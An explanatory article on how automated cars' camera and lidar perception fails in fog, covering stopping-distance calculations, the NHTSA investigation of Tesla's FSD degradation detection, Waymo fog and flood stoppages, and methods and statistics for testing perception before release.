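Suppose the detector first finds an obstacle 50 metres ahead and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road. If the car's computer applies the brakes after half a second, the car can stop before the obstacle from speeds up to about 83 km/h. If a driver must brake instead and needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the limit is about 51 km/h.

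| Obstacle first detected at | Computer brakes after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 56 km/h | 29 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 86 km/h |

Fog often leaves the road wet. If the car can then brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the two maximum speeds for stopping within 50 metres fall to 72 and 47 km/h.

Above these speeds, a slow response greatly increases the speed of impact. At 83 km/h, the driver in this example covers 58 metres in 2.5 seconds and so hits the obstacle before braking. At 100 km/h, even a car that brakes by itself after half a second hits it at about 59 km/h. Avoiding a vehicle moving in the same direction takes less distance, because the driver only has to slow to its speed. A driver at 90 km/h who comes up behind a lorry doing 60 needs a gap of 26 metres to do this, allowing for the same 2.5-second delay.

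By the same formula, a driver who is travelling at 100 km/h and needs 2.5 seconds to respond takes 125 metres to stop, so a warning has to come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle at that speed. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, neither the driver nor the camera can see an obstacle 125 metres away. A useful warning therefore has to be triggered by the fog itself, before the car detects anything in it.

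### Why more frames may not help

If a detector missed half of all pedestrians in any single frame, and its misses were independent from frame to frame, it would miss the same person in ten consecutive frames only 0.1% of the time.

In fog, the cause of a miss, such as a pedestrian's dark coat or the thickness of the fog, usually lasts from one frame to the next. Suppose half the pedestrians wear light coats and the detector misses them in 10% of frames, while the other half wear dark coats and it misses them in 90%. The average miss rate is 50%, but the share of pedestrians missed ten times in a row is 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17%, compared with 0.1% if every pedestrian had an independent 50% chance of being missed in each frame.

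| Miss rate in a single frame | Missed in 10 frames out of 10 | Missed in 30 frames out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.1% | almost none |
| 10% for half, 90% for the other half | 17% | 2% |
| 1% for half, 99% for the other half | 45% | 37% |

All three detectors would have the same recall on single images, so only labelled sequences could tell them apart.

Frames become more informative as the car gets closer. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian keeps 9% of their contrast at 40 metres and 21% at 26 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers the 14 metres between these points in one second, which uses up much of its stopping distance. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react can stop within 26 metres only from 30 km/h or less.

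Thousands of vehicles run the same software, so their misses can also be correlated. If one fails to detect a stopped lorry in a fog bank, the next will probably miss it too.

### The US investigation of Tesla

The best-documented case of such failures on public roads concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), an optional driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after receiving four reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of reduced visibility. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), attributes the poor visibility to "conditions such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust". One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.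 The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

NHTSA's summaries do not specify which crash happened in which conditions, so the number that involved fog is not public. The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. The car was a 2021 Model Y, and the other three in the original group were Model 3s, according to the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Bloomberg, which published video of the fatal crash in 2025, reported that the car was driving into a low sun in Arizona. The one known death therefore seems to have involved glare, and it is weak evidence about fog.

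On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall. By then, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. It learned of seven from the media or the crash reports that manufacturers must file, and of two from Tesla.

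The agency had also narrowed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024, it described the defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes it as a failure of FSD's degradation detection to detect when the system is degraded and to warn the driver. The narrower description suits a driver-assistance system, but it makes the case depend on the function that researchers have found hardest to get right.

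Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency does not give the timing in seconds. If an alert came one second before impact at 100 km/h, the car would be 28 metres from the obstacle, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond would not start braking before the crash.

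The agency learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, where the warning again came too late or not at all. In each crash, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the monitor failed together, as one would expect if poor visibility affected both.

The cases show that the monitor fails in customers' cars, in conditions that the agency calls common. They do not show how often it fails. If it alerts the driver in time and the driver brakes, there is usually no crash, and so no crash report. A collection of crashes will therefore contain mostly failed warnings even if the monitor works well nearly all the time.

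### The update and the three crashes

Tesla filed its report of the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. It later analysed the nine crashes and found that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. The update might still not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if it comes early enough and the driver responds.

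NHTSA opened the engineering analysis in March 2026 with a second document, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency wrote that the available data raise concerns about degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

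### The request for detection distances in fog

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, several of them for measurements that published research on bad weather mostly lacks. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects an object, and the greatest at which it classifies one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the visibility or fog density at which each distance applies. With these figures and the stopping formula, an engineer could calculate a safe speed for each fog density.

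The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It asks which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise at all. For two versions of the monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it requests the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, and the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses at the threshold Tesla uses.

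According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the colour of Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks for Tesla's reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. The change made the warning less noticeable, since a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to notice a sound than a yellow symbol, though Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as sparing drivers the noise of false alarms. NHTSA also asks how Tesla has reduced false braking in poor visibility since April 2023 and whether this made the system miss more real hazards, a trade-off that every confidence threshold involves.

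In the letter, NHTSA also cites an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the test records and messages behind it. Tesla has not published the document, and readers cannot tell from the title alone what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply and faced fines of up to $139 million if it did not. As of early December 2026, neither a reply nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public. After a crash in California on 13 October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. NHTSA has not found that a defect exists and could close the case without a recall.

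### Tesla's account

Axios (2024) reported that Tesla did not answer a request for comment when the investigation opened, so its position has to be inferred from what it has told NHTSA and the public. When the company dropped radar, chief executive Elon Musk wrote in a post quoted by Jalopnik that vision had become so good that radar reduced the system's signal-to-noise ratio.

In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", which, according to NHTSA's summary of the call, eliminates degradation from glare. Tesla has published few details, but the phrase presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. This could plausibly help with glare, because processing can clip bright areas in which the sensor still recorded some detail. It cannot restore detail where the light saturated the sensor.

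In fog, raw readings would help less. In the earlier example, a pedestrian is 100 metres away at a visibility of 50 metres, and their coat differs from the background by a tenth of one brightness step. Raw readings come in finer steps, so they could register this difference. But if the number of photons in each pixel varies randomly by 1%, the noise is about 2 steps, or 20 times the signal. Averaging over the roughly 23 pixels the pedestrian covers would reduce the noise to about 0.4 steps, still four times the signal. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns glare, and the agency has asked for the tests behind it. The agency also wants to know, for each crash, whether photon counting was installed and whether it would have helped.

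Tesla's public statements about bad weather go further than its statements to the regulator. NHTSA quotes a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The agency asks whether each statement matches what the system does in tests. A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when fog appears, and NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were impairing the system.

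In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list better speed handling in bad weather and a vision network trained on millions of internet videos. Both could help in fog, since a lower speed shortens the stopping distance and broad training data has improved detection in bad weather. The notes include no results by visibility. According to the notes, Tesla has also made driver monitoring less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles. This works against the other changes in fog, because an inattentive driver takes longer to take over and needs an earlier warning at higher speeds.

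### Driverless taxis in fog and floods

A driverless taxi cannot hand control to a passenger, so its operator has to decide in advance what the car will do when visibility is too poor for it to drive, and usually has it stop. In April 2023, local press reported that five Waymo robotaxis had stopped on a residential street in San Francisco in dense early-morning fog, blocking traffic. Waymo said it was planning software updates to improve how its cars handled fog and pulled over.

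These cars apparently recognised that the fog was too thick and responded to it, which NHTSA suspects Tesla's system of failing to do. They stopped in a poor place, although on a quiet street at dawn this mainly causes delay. The five cars also did the same thing together, which shows how shared software makes cars behave alike. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions two larger stoppages unrelated to fog. A power cut in San Francisco halted Waymo cars in the middle of streets in 2025, and at least a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in April 2026.

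Floods have caused Waymo more trouble than fog has. In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in several southern US cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads. Semafor reports six cities and describes footage of a car in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* lists five: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. The same month, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven into floodwater in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. A software recall usually means updating the cars without returning them to a workshop.

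The newspaper attributes the problem to a software issue, which could be a failure of perception or of decision-making. A car might not detect the water, since a flat, wet surface can look like a road and reflects much of a lidar's light away from the sensor. It might detect the water but underestimate or overestimate the depth, which is hard to measure from above. Or it might estimate the depth correctly and drive on because its planner's rules allowed it. Better sensors or training would address the first error, and changing the planner's rules would address the last. Waymo responded by tightening the weather limits on its cars while it worked on further safeguards. Tighter limits reduce the risk from all three errors, so this response does not indicate which one occurred.

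The limits were still not enough six months later, when heavy rain flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area on a Wednesday in November 2026. CBS News reported that one Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded road. Waymo suspended service at around 11 that morning. The following Monday, it paused service at 4 a.m. because storms were forecast, and said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads."

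Keeping the fleet off the road has an advantage over any monitor in the car, because the decision does not rely on cameras that may already be failing. It works well for large storms, which forecasters can predict days ahead. Fog is harder to plan for, as it can form within an hour and fill one valley while the next stays clear. An operator that paused service across San Francisco whenever fog was possible would seldom run. Robotaxis therefore still need to recognise fog themselves, with the forecast as an additional check.

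Waymo and Tesla differ partly because of their business models. Waymo owns its cars and can recall all of them with one decision, whereas Tesla's customers choose when to drive. But Tesla also controls the software, and could make FSD unavailable where a weather service reports dense fog. That would make FSD somewhat less appealing, because Tesla advertises it as working everywhere.

### Human drivers in fog

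Human drivers also crash in fog, with the US Federal Highway Administration reporting annual averages of more than 38,700 crashes, 16,300 injuries and 600 deaths, although these figures are more than a decade old. That is about 1.6 deaths per 100 crashes, compared with roughly 0.6 for all police-reported US crashes. Fog crashes may be deadlier because drivers brake late, or because more of these crashes happen on fast rural roads. In October 2023, fog mixed with smoke from marsh fires led to a pile-up of more than 150 vehicles on a Louisiana motorway, which killed at least seven people.

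These totals cannot be converted into a risk per kilometre, because nobody counts the kilometres people drive in fog. If 1% of all driving is in fog, the 600 deaths imply a risk of death per kilometre about 1.6 times that in other weather; if only 0.1% is, the risk is about 16 times as high. The standard for an automated car would differ greatly depending on which estimate is used.

Automated and human driving are difficult to compare. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles. The automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most conditions, but at dawn and dusk their odds were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles.

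Low light may well be part of the reason, which would fit camera detectors' poor scores at night. But the study covers only crashes, not kilometres driven, so its ratio also rises if automated vehicles drive more at dusk. It also mixes vehicles that have lidar and radar with some that have only cameras. No study seems to have compared the crash rates of automated and human-driven cars in fog of similar density.

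### What the crash record can and cannot show

Nine crashes are too few to measure a trend. If a system causes an average of nine such crashes over a certain mileage, chance alone will produce four or fewer about once in every 18 times it covers that distance. Tesla could therefore release an update that did not reduce the risk of a crash, see the number of crashes halve, and reasonably think the update had worked.

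The count is also likely to be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Jalopnik mentions a separate federal inquiry into late crash reports from Tesla. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety statistics as evidence of dangerous gaps in NHTSA's data. Outsiders can check little of this, partly because the federal records contain redactions. Hill and Parkinson (2026) also raise this problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

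Poor visibility may go unrecorded even in crashes that appear in the data. A police officer who arrives 20 minutes after a crash may find that the fog has cleared. The car's video is better evidence, but someone has to watch it, and a search for footage that the software labelled as foggy will miss any fog the software failed to recognise.

Tesla's safety figures combine all weather, so they do not show how safe Full Self-Driving (FSD) is in fog or other adverse conditions. According to the summary in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars with FSD engaged travel 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, defined as those in which an airbag deploys. Teslas driven manually with automatic emergency braking and similar aids travel about 2.1 million, so FSD is more than twice as safe by this measure.

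Such an average can hide a severe problem in fog. Suppose cars drive a billion miles with FSD and have 196 major collisions, or one per 5.1 million miles. Suppose also that 10 of those collisions happen during a million miles driven in fog. The rate in fog is then one collision per 100,000 miles, about 20 times the average for manually driven Teslas in all weather. Excluding fog would improve the overall figure only from 5.1 to 5.4 million miles per collision.

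The average may also make FSD look safer than it is because people drive some of the most dangerous miles by hand. Drivers who distrust the system in fog switch it off, and the system sometimes hands over control when visibility is too poor for its cameras. Any collisions on those miles then count against manual driving. NHTSA limits this effect in its own investigation by including any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before it.

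The record also doesn't include any crashes that FSD prevented. A tired driver in thin fog might do worse alone than with a system that brakes after half a second. The nine cases are consistent with FSD reducing the number of crashes in moderate fog while causing some in dense fog or glare.

Settling this would require the mileage driven in fog with FSD and without it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by weather. Tesla could estimate mileage in fog by matching its cars' locations with visibility readings from airports and roadside weather stations. These readings miss small fog banks, but they would apply equally to both kinds of mileage.

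## How perception is tested for fog before release

Developers have to look for perception failures in fog before release, because someone may be hurt if a crash is what reveals them. Suppose a company wants to approve an automated car for light fog at speeds up to 80 km/h. It would state the thickest fog the car may drive in, list what could go wrong there, test the detector on labelled images, simulate the whole car, test it on a closed track and finally drive it on public roads with a safety driver. Developers describe much the same steps but publish few of their pass marks, so the pass marks below are illustrative.

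### The visibility limit and the list of hazards

The limit has to be a number because people mean different things by fog. *A fog blog* (2021), published by the robotaxi company Waymo, calls a visibility of 500 metres very foggy, whereas Mohamed and Huang regard anything above 300 metres as mild haze.

Suppose the company chooses a visibility of 200 metres. On a wet road, a car at 80 km/h that responds in half a second needs 61 metres to stop. If the tracker needs another half second to confirm a new object, the detector must detect a pedestrian 72 metres away. At that distance, the fog leaves 34% of the pedestrian's contrast.

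The car also has to recognise when the fog is too thick. If its estimate of the attenuation coefficient β can be 20% too low, the car may estimate visibility at 250 metres when it is really 200. A car with a 200-metre limit should therefore start to slow down or leave the road when its estimate falls to 250. A company that cannot show how accurate the car's estimate is has no usable limit and should not proceed.

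Engineers then list triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a system's limitations even when nothing is broken. For fog, these might include a pedestrian in dark clothes, an unlit lorry stopped beyond a bend, oncoming high beams at night and droplets on the lens. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the self-driving truck company's own account, sorts scenarios by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck handles them safely. Aurora classed icy roads as known and unsafe, so it did not deploy its trucks on them. The hardest group is the unsafe scenarios nobody has thought of, which Aurora looks for through brainstorming, simulation and driving. A known hazard blocks release unless there is a countermeasure or restriction for it.

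### Tests on labelled images

The company next runs the detector on labelled foggy images, with the same confidence threshold as in the car, and measures recall for each type of road user, distance and visibility. If the detector often misses pedestrians 72 metres away when visibility is 200 metres, the car cannot be released for 80 km/h. It might still qualify for a lower speed. If the detector reliably finds pedestrians 50 metres away, the car can stop for them at speeds up to about 64 km/h.

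Aurora reports that most of its perception tests come from real drives. Specialists label an object in a recording, such as debris in the lane, and engineers then check whether each new version of the software detects it. A company can do the same with all its foggy recordings. A new version that misses cyclists the old one detected should not be released, even if its mAP is higher.

### Raising the severity until a detector fails

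A test at a few fixed fog densities does not show exactly where a detector starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, propose increasing the severity in small steps until it does. They run the detector on a clear photograph and record the class and position of its best box. Software then adds fog at 2.5% of its maximum strength, then 5%, and so on up to 100%. The first failure is the lowest strength at which the class changes or the new box no longer overlaps the original one enough:

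first failure(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

Here x is the photograph, M is the detector and φ(x, i) is the photograph with weather of strength i added. If a detector first fails at 60% of maximum strength in one photograph and at 80% in another, its average is 70%. Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 100 photographs, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO. The table shows the detectors' averages.

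| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLO11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 70.0 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Rain | 62.1 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| Snow | 36.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | 12.5 |
| Shadow | 51.2 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 10.4 |
| Sun flare | 84.4 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Brightening | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Darkening | 98.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

Faster R-CNN kept detecting longest in every condition, while the newer YOLO model did little better than the older one. The gap between Faster R-CNN and Detectron2 is hard to interpret because Detectron2 is a software library whose standard detectors include versions of Faster R-CNN. Settings such as the confidence threshold may explain much of the gap.

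The 70% figure for fog is an average, so many photographs must have failed at lower strengths, though Pettersen and Zhu call it a limit that provides "actionable safety information". The standard deviation was 18 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 28 for YOLO11s. A limit two standard deviations below the average would be 33% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for YOLO11s, and would cover about 98% of photographs if the values followed a bell curve.

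The test also measures stability rather than correctness. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the clear photograph, it cannot fail by missing the same pedestrian in fog. Because the method tracks only the best box, a detector can pass by still detecting a large car even if it stops detecting every cyclist. These limits may explain why detectors score well on darkened images but poorly on real night images. Darkening a daytime photograph also does not necessarily add the noise that a real camera produces at night.

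Some results probably reflect the weather software more than the detectors. In snow, every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then recovered as the snow grew heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute such jumps to the software. Because a detector that fails at 20% might work again at 40%, a faster search that repeatedly halves the range could miss the first failure.

A second experiment tested detectors that find cones on a racetrack. Training on artificial bad weather raised the average over all seven conditions from 83.9% to 89.6%, but further training did not raise it any higher. The detectors with weather training did worse than the original in snow, and the results for fog showed no clear pattern.

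The method would be much more useful to a carmaker if the strength corresponded to a measured visibility, as Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge. The fog equation makes this possible where the distance to each object is known. Engineers could raise β instead of a percentage and record when the detector loses each labelled road user. If it first lost a pedestrian 72 metres away at a β of 0.012 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 250 metres, the car would fail the test, because its limit allows driving in visibility as low as 200 metres.

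### Simulating the whole vehicle

A detection error does not always cause a crash. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detection box that is much too small around a vehicle 30 metres away, which need not lead to a wrong path. But an error can also make the car steer or accelerate in a way that worsens its next view. Developers therefore test in a closed loop, connecting the complete driving software to a simulator that responds to its actions.

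Popular simulators made fog mainly a visual effect, with no influence on lidar. Li and colleagues added fog's weakening and scattering of laser pulses to CARLA, the simulator used for FogDrive. The echo from an object at distance R is proportional to:

reflectivity × exp(−2αR) / R²

Here α is the fog's attenuation coefficient for the laser. If α is 0.06 per metre, an object 40 metres away returns an echo 44 times weaker than it would at 20 metres. Distance accounts for a factor of 4 and the fog for a factor of 11. The simulated lidar reports only the strongest echo, so an echo from the fog can replace a pedestrian's.

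Li and colleagues also searched for dangerous combinations of weather, traffic and routes instead of picking them at random. In 100 simulated tests, their search found about four times as many failures as an earlier program, DriveFuzz. These counts measure the search's efficiency, not how often such failures would happen on real roads.

Timing can distort the results too. If a simulator takes two seconds to compute one second of driving, a planner that makes ten plans per real second makes twenty per simulated second, so the car appears to react faster than it would on a road. Li and colleagues therefore synchronised the planner's clock with the simulator's.

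Engineers should not release the car in the example until they have found the cause of every simulated collision at a visibility above 200 metres, and of every run in which the fog thickens past the limit and the car neither slows down nor pulls over. If they blame the simulator, they should have to show the error in it.

### Generated scenes for rare weather

Developers can also rebuild a scene from a recorded drive. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains that these reconstructions depend on what the original sensors captured and work poorly for new situations. It instead presents a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images in response to the car's actions.

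Waymo (2026) describes a similar system, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3. Waymo says the system generates both camera and lidar data, can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, and lets engineers change the weather, including adding fog, with a text prompt. Engineers can also choose where to place road users, so they could test the same crossing pedestrian in clear air and in fog.

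A generated image of fog can look convincing and still be a poor test. A prompt such as "foggy" doesn't specify a visibility, and the network might leave distant pedestrians clearer than real fog would. Waymo's post reports no comparison with real fog. A basic check would be to measure contrast at known distances in the generated images. At a visibility of 200 metres, an object 60 metres away should keep about 41% of its contrast. The lidar data and camera images should also represent the same fog density. Waymo's cars also rely on radar in fog, but the post does not mention simulated radar.

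### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator can give engineers false confidence if its conditions are too easy, or waste their time if it produces failures that do not occur in reality.

Both happened in an experiment reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025). The researchers drove a small car around indoor tracks and ran the same tests with a virtual copy. They also tested the real car with simulated sensor data, and with virtual obstacles inserted into its real sensor data. They compared two driving systems, a modular one that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and a single network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The table shows how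 many runs ended with the car hitting something or leaving its lane.

| System and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| single network, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| single network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

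On an easier course, both systems passed every run in every mode, so agreement on easy tests is weak evidence about hard ones. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight real runs, so its failures came from perception.

The experiment involved few runs, used a toy-sized car indoors, and did not include fog, so its results may not apply to cars on roads. But it suggests that simulated sensor data can be the weakest part of a test, and this is the part that fog affects. Inserting virtual objects into real sensor data worked best. A developer could similarly add rendered fog to live camera images from a car on a clear test track, although the known errors of rendered fog would remain.

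Other evidence is limited. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports 10,782 simulated scenarios and a few runs with a physical vehicle, in which perception degraded as the researchers expected from the simulations. This supports the general trend but doesn't show that the same scenarios failed both in simulation and with the physical vehicle. Practitioners at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), reported that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception.

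To trust a simulator for fog, a developer needs paired tests that place the same objects at the same distances in real and simulated fog of equal density. If a car fails 20 of 200 real tests and the simulator reproduces 15 of those failures, the simulator has missed a quarter of them, even if its results match the real ones in 95% of all tests. Matching individual failures matters more than matching their total number, because a simulator could also produce 20 failures in entirely different scenes.

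### From the test track to public roads

Engineers can use a closed track to check the simulator and to stage encounters too dangerous for public roads. Aurora uses tracks to collect data on rare cases such as people lying in the road. To test a car in light fog, a company could move a dummy into its path and repeat the test with different clothing, distances and speeds. The company would have to wait for natural fog or produce its own, which drifts in open air. A collision blocks release if the car should have been able to avoid it. Passing is limited evidence of safety, since 20 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true failure rate of 14%.

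Testing then moves to public roads, where the traffic and fog are unplanned and a trained driver is ready to take over. The company should halt the release if that driver has to brake for a road user the car failed to detect, or if the car estimates visibility at 300 metres where an instrument measures 150. The company must also test how the car stops. Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023) describes cars that blocked a street.

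Most of what is known about companies' own tests comes from the companies. Waymo says it has fitted cars with mobile weather stations that measure fog density, and that it simulates fog when there is none outside. According to Popular Science's *Self-driving cars are turning into hyperlocal weather stations*, Waymo combined readings from visibility instruments with data from the cars' cameras, radar and lidar to measure visibility, and used the results to map fog in San Francisco. Waymo (2022) lists sensor performance in the city's fog among its safety checks.

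Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says that the company's system handles fog and that the company validates it through road driving, closed-course tests and simulation. Neither this post nor the 2021 one gives a miss rate, a pass mark or the lowest visibility at which the cars may drive.

Aurora says its trucks slow down when rain, snow or fog reduces visibility. When it was preparing to launch driverless trucks in 2025, the company planned to add driving in bad weather later. In February 2026, it announced that the trucks could drive without a human in rain, fog and heavy wind (Aurora, 2026). Bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time the previous year. Aurora therefore had a good reason to develop the capability but also a strong commercial incentive to approve it, so published test results would be valuable.

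### How many kilometres would be enough

Suppose the company wants to show that its car has fewer than one failure per million kilometres in fog. It first has to define a failure, for example a collision that a careful driver would have avoided. If failures occur independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving m kilometres without one is exp(−rm). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%:

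exp(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

If the target failure rate r is one per million kilometres, the required test distance m is 3 million kilometres, all driven in fog without a failure. If 1% of the fleet's driving is in fog, the cars have to drive 300 million kilometres in total to cover that distance. Each failure increases the distance required.

| Failures during the test | Kilometres in fog | Total if 1% is in fog | Total if 0.1% is in fog |
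|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 300 million | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 470 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 630 million | 6.3 billion |

Even a car ten times safer than required, with one failure per 10 million kilometres, would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in its first 3 million kilometres.

Waymo reported nearly 200 million autonomous miles in February 2026, or about 320 million kilometres. If 1% of that distance was in fog, Waymo has driven just over 3 million kilometres in fog, but over years and with changing software and sensors. Aurora had covered 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and reported no collisions attributed to its system. Even if every mile had been in fog, this would show only that the rate of such collisions in fog was below one per 134,000 kilometres.

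Poor performance in fog barely lowers a model's average accuracy, so that average can't replace test mileage in fog. If 1% of road users appear in fog and recall for them drops from 90% to 50%, overall recall falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

Software updates make the task harder, since retraining a network can change its output for any image. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that software changes can require new evidence. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would take 1,000 days to cover 300 million kilometres. If the company updates the software every 60 days, each version covers 18 million kilometres, including 180,000 in fog. Even with no failures, the company could show only that the failure rate in fog is below one per 60,000 kilometres, which is far short of the target.

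Sending test cars to foggy places cuts the total test distance from 300 million kilometres to 3 million. Staging dangerous encounters can cut it further. Suppose that once every 1,000 kilometres, a car in fog meets an obstacle that requires hard braking. To have fewer than one failure per million kilometres, the car must fail in fewer than one of every 1,000 such encounters. By the same formula, 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show that it meets this limit.

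That calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the obstacles appear every 500 kilometres, the company needs 6,000 encounters. The encounters also have to vary as real ones do, because 3,000 runs with the same dummy test only one kind of pedestrian. Staged tests also leave out hazards that the testers didn't anticipate.

Developers can simulate thousands of encounters overnight and repeat them for every update. Replaying old recordings can also show whether a new version behaves like the previous one in the same fog, which gives some reason to count the mileage driven with the earlier version. But simulation reduces the need for real driving only to the extent that it reproduces real failures. For example, if simulated fog leaves a pedestrian in a dark coat too visible at 72 metres, more simulated driving will not reveal that the detector misses such pedestrians in real fog.

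## Standards and approval rules for bad weather

No developer can drive enough foggy kilometres to prove each new software version safe, so standards bodies and regulators have to decide what other evidence is enough. Industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Approval rules, which are binding, determine who examines the evidence and whether they do so before or after the car goes on sale.

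### Five standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose an automated car's detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat 40 metres ahead, in fog with a visibility of 100 metres. The fog reduces the pedestrian's contrast to 30% of what it would be in clear air. The camera, computer and software are working as designed.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a programming error. It was written on the assumption that a system working as its designers intended is safe, so it does not cover a fault-free detector that misses objects in fog. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does. It lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes of hazards in systems without faults, and adds that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. In its terms, the detector's weakness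 is a functional insufficiency, and the fog is the triggering condition that turns it into dangerous behaviour. The standard applies to driver assistance as well as automated driving, and it also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

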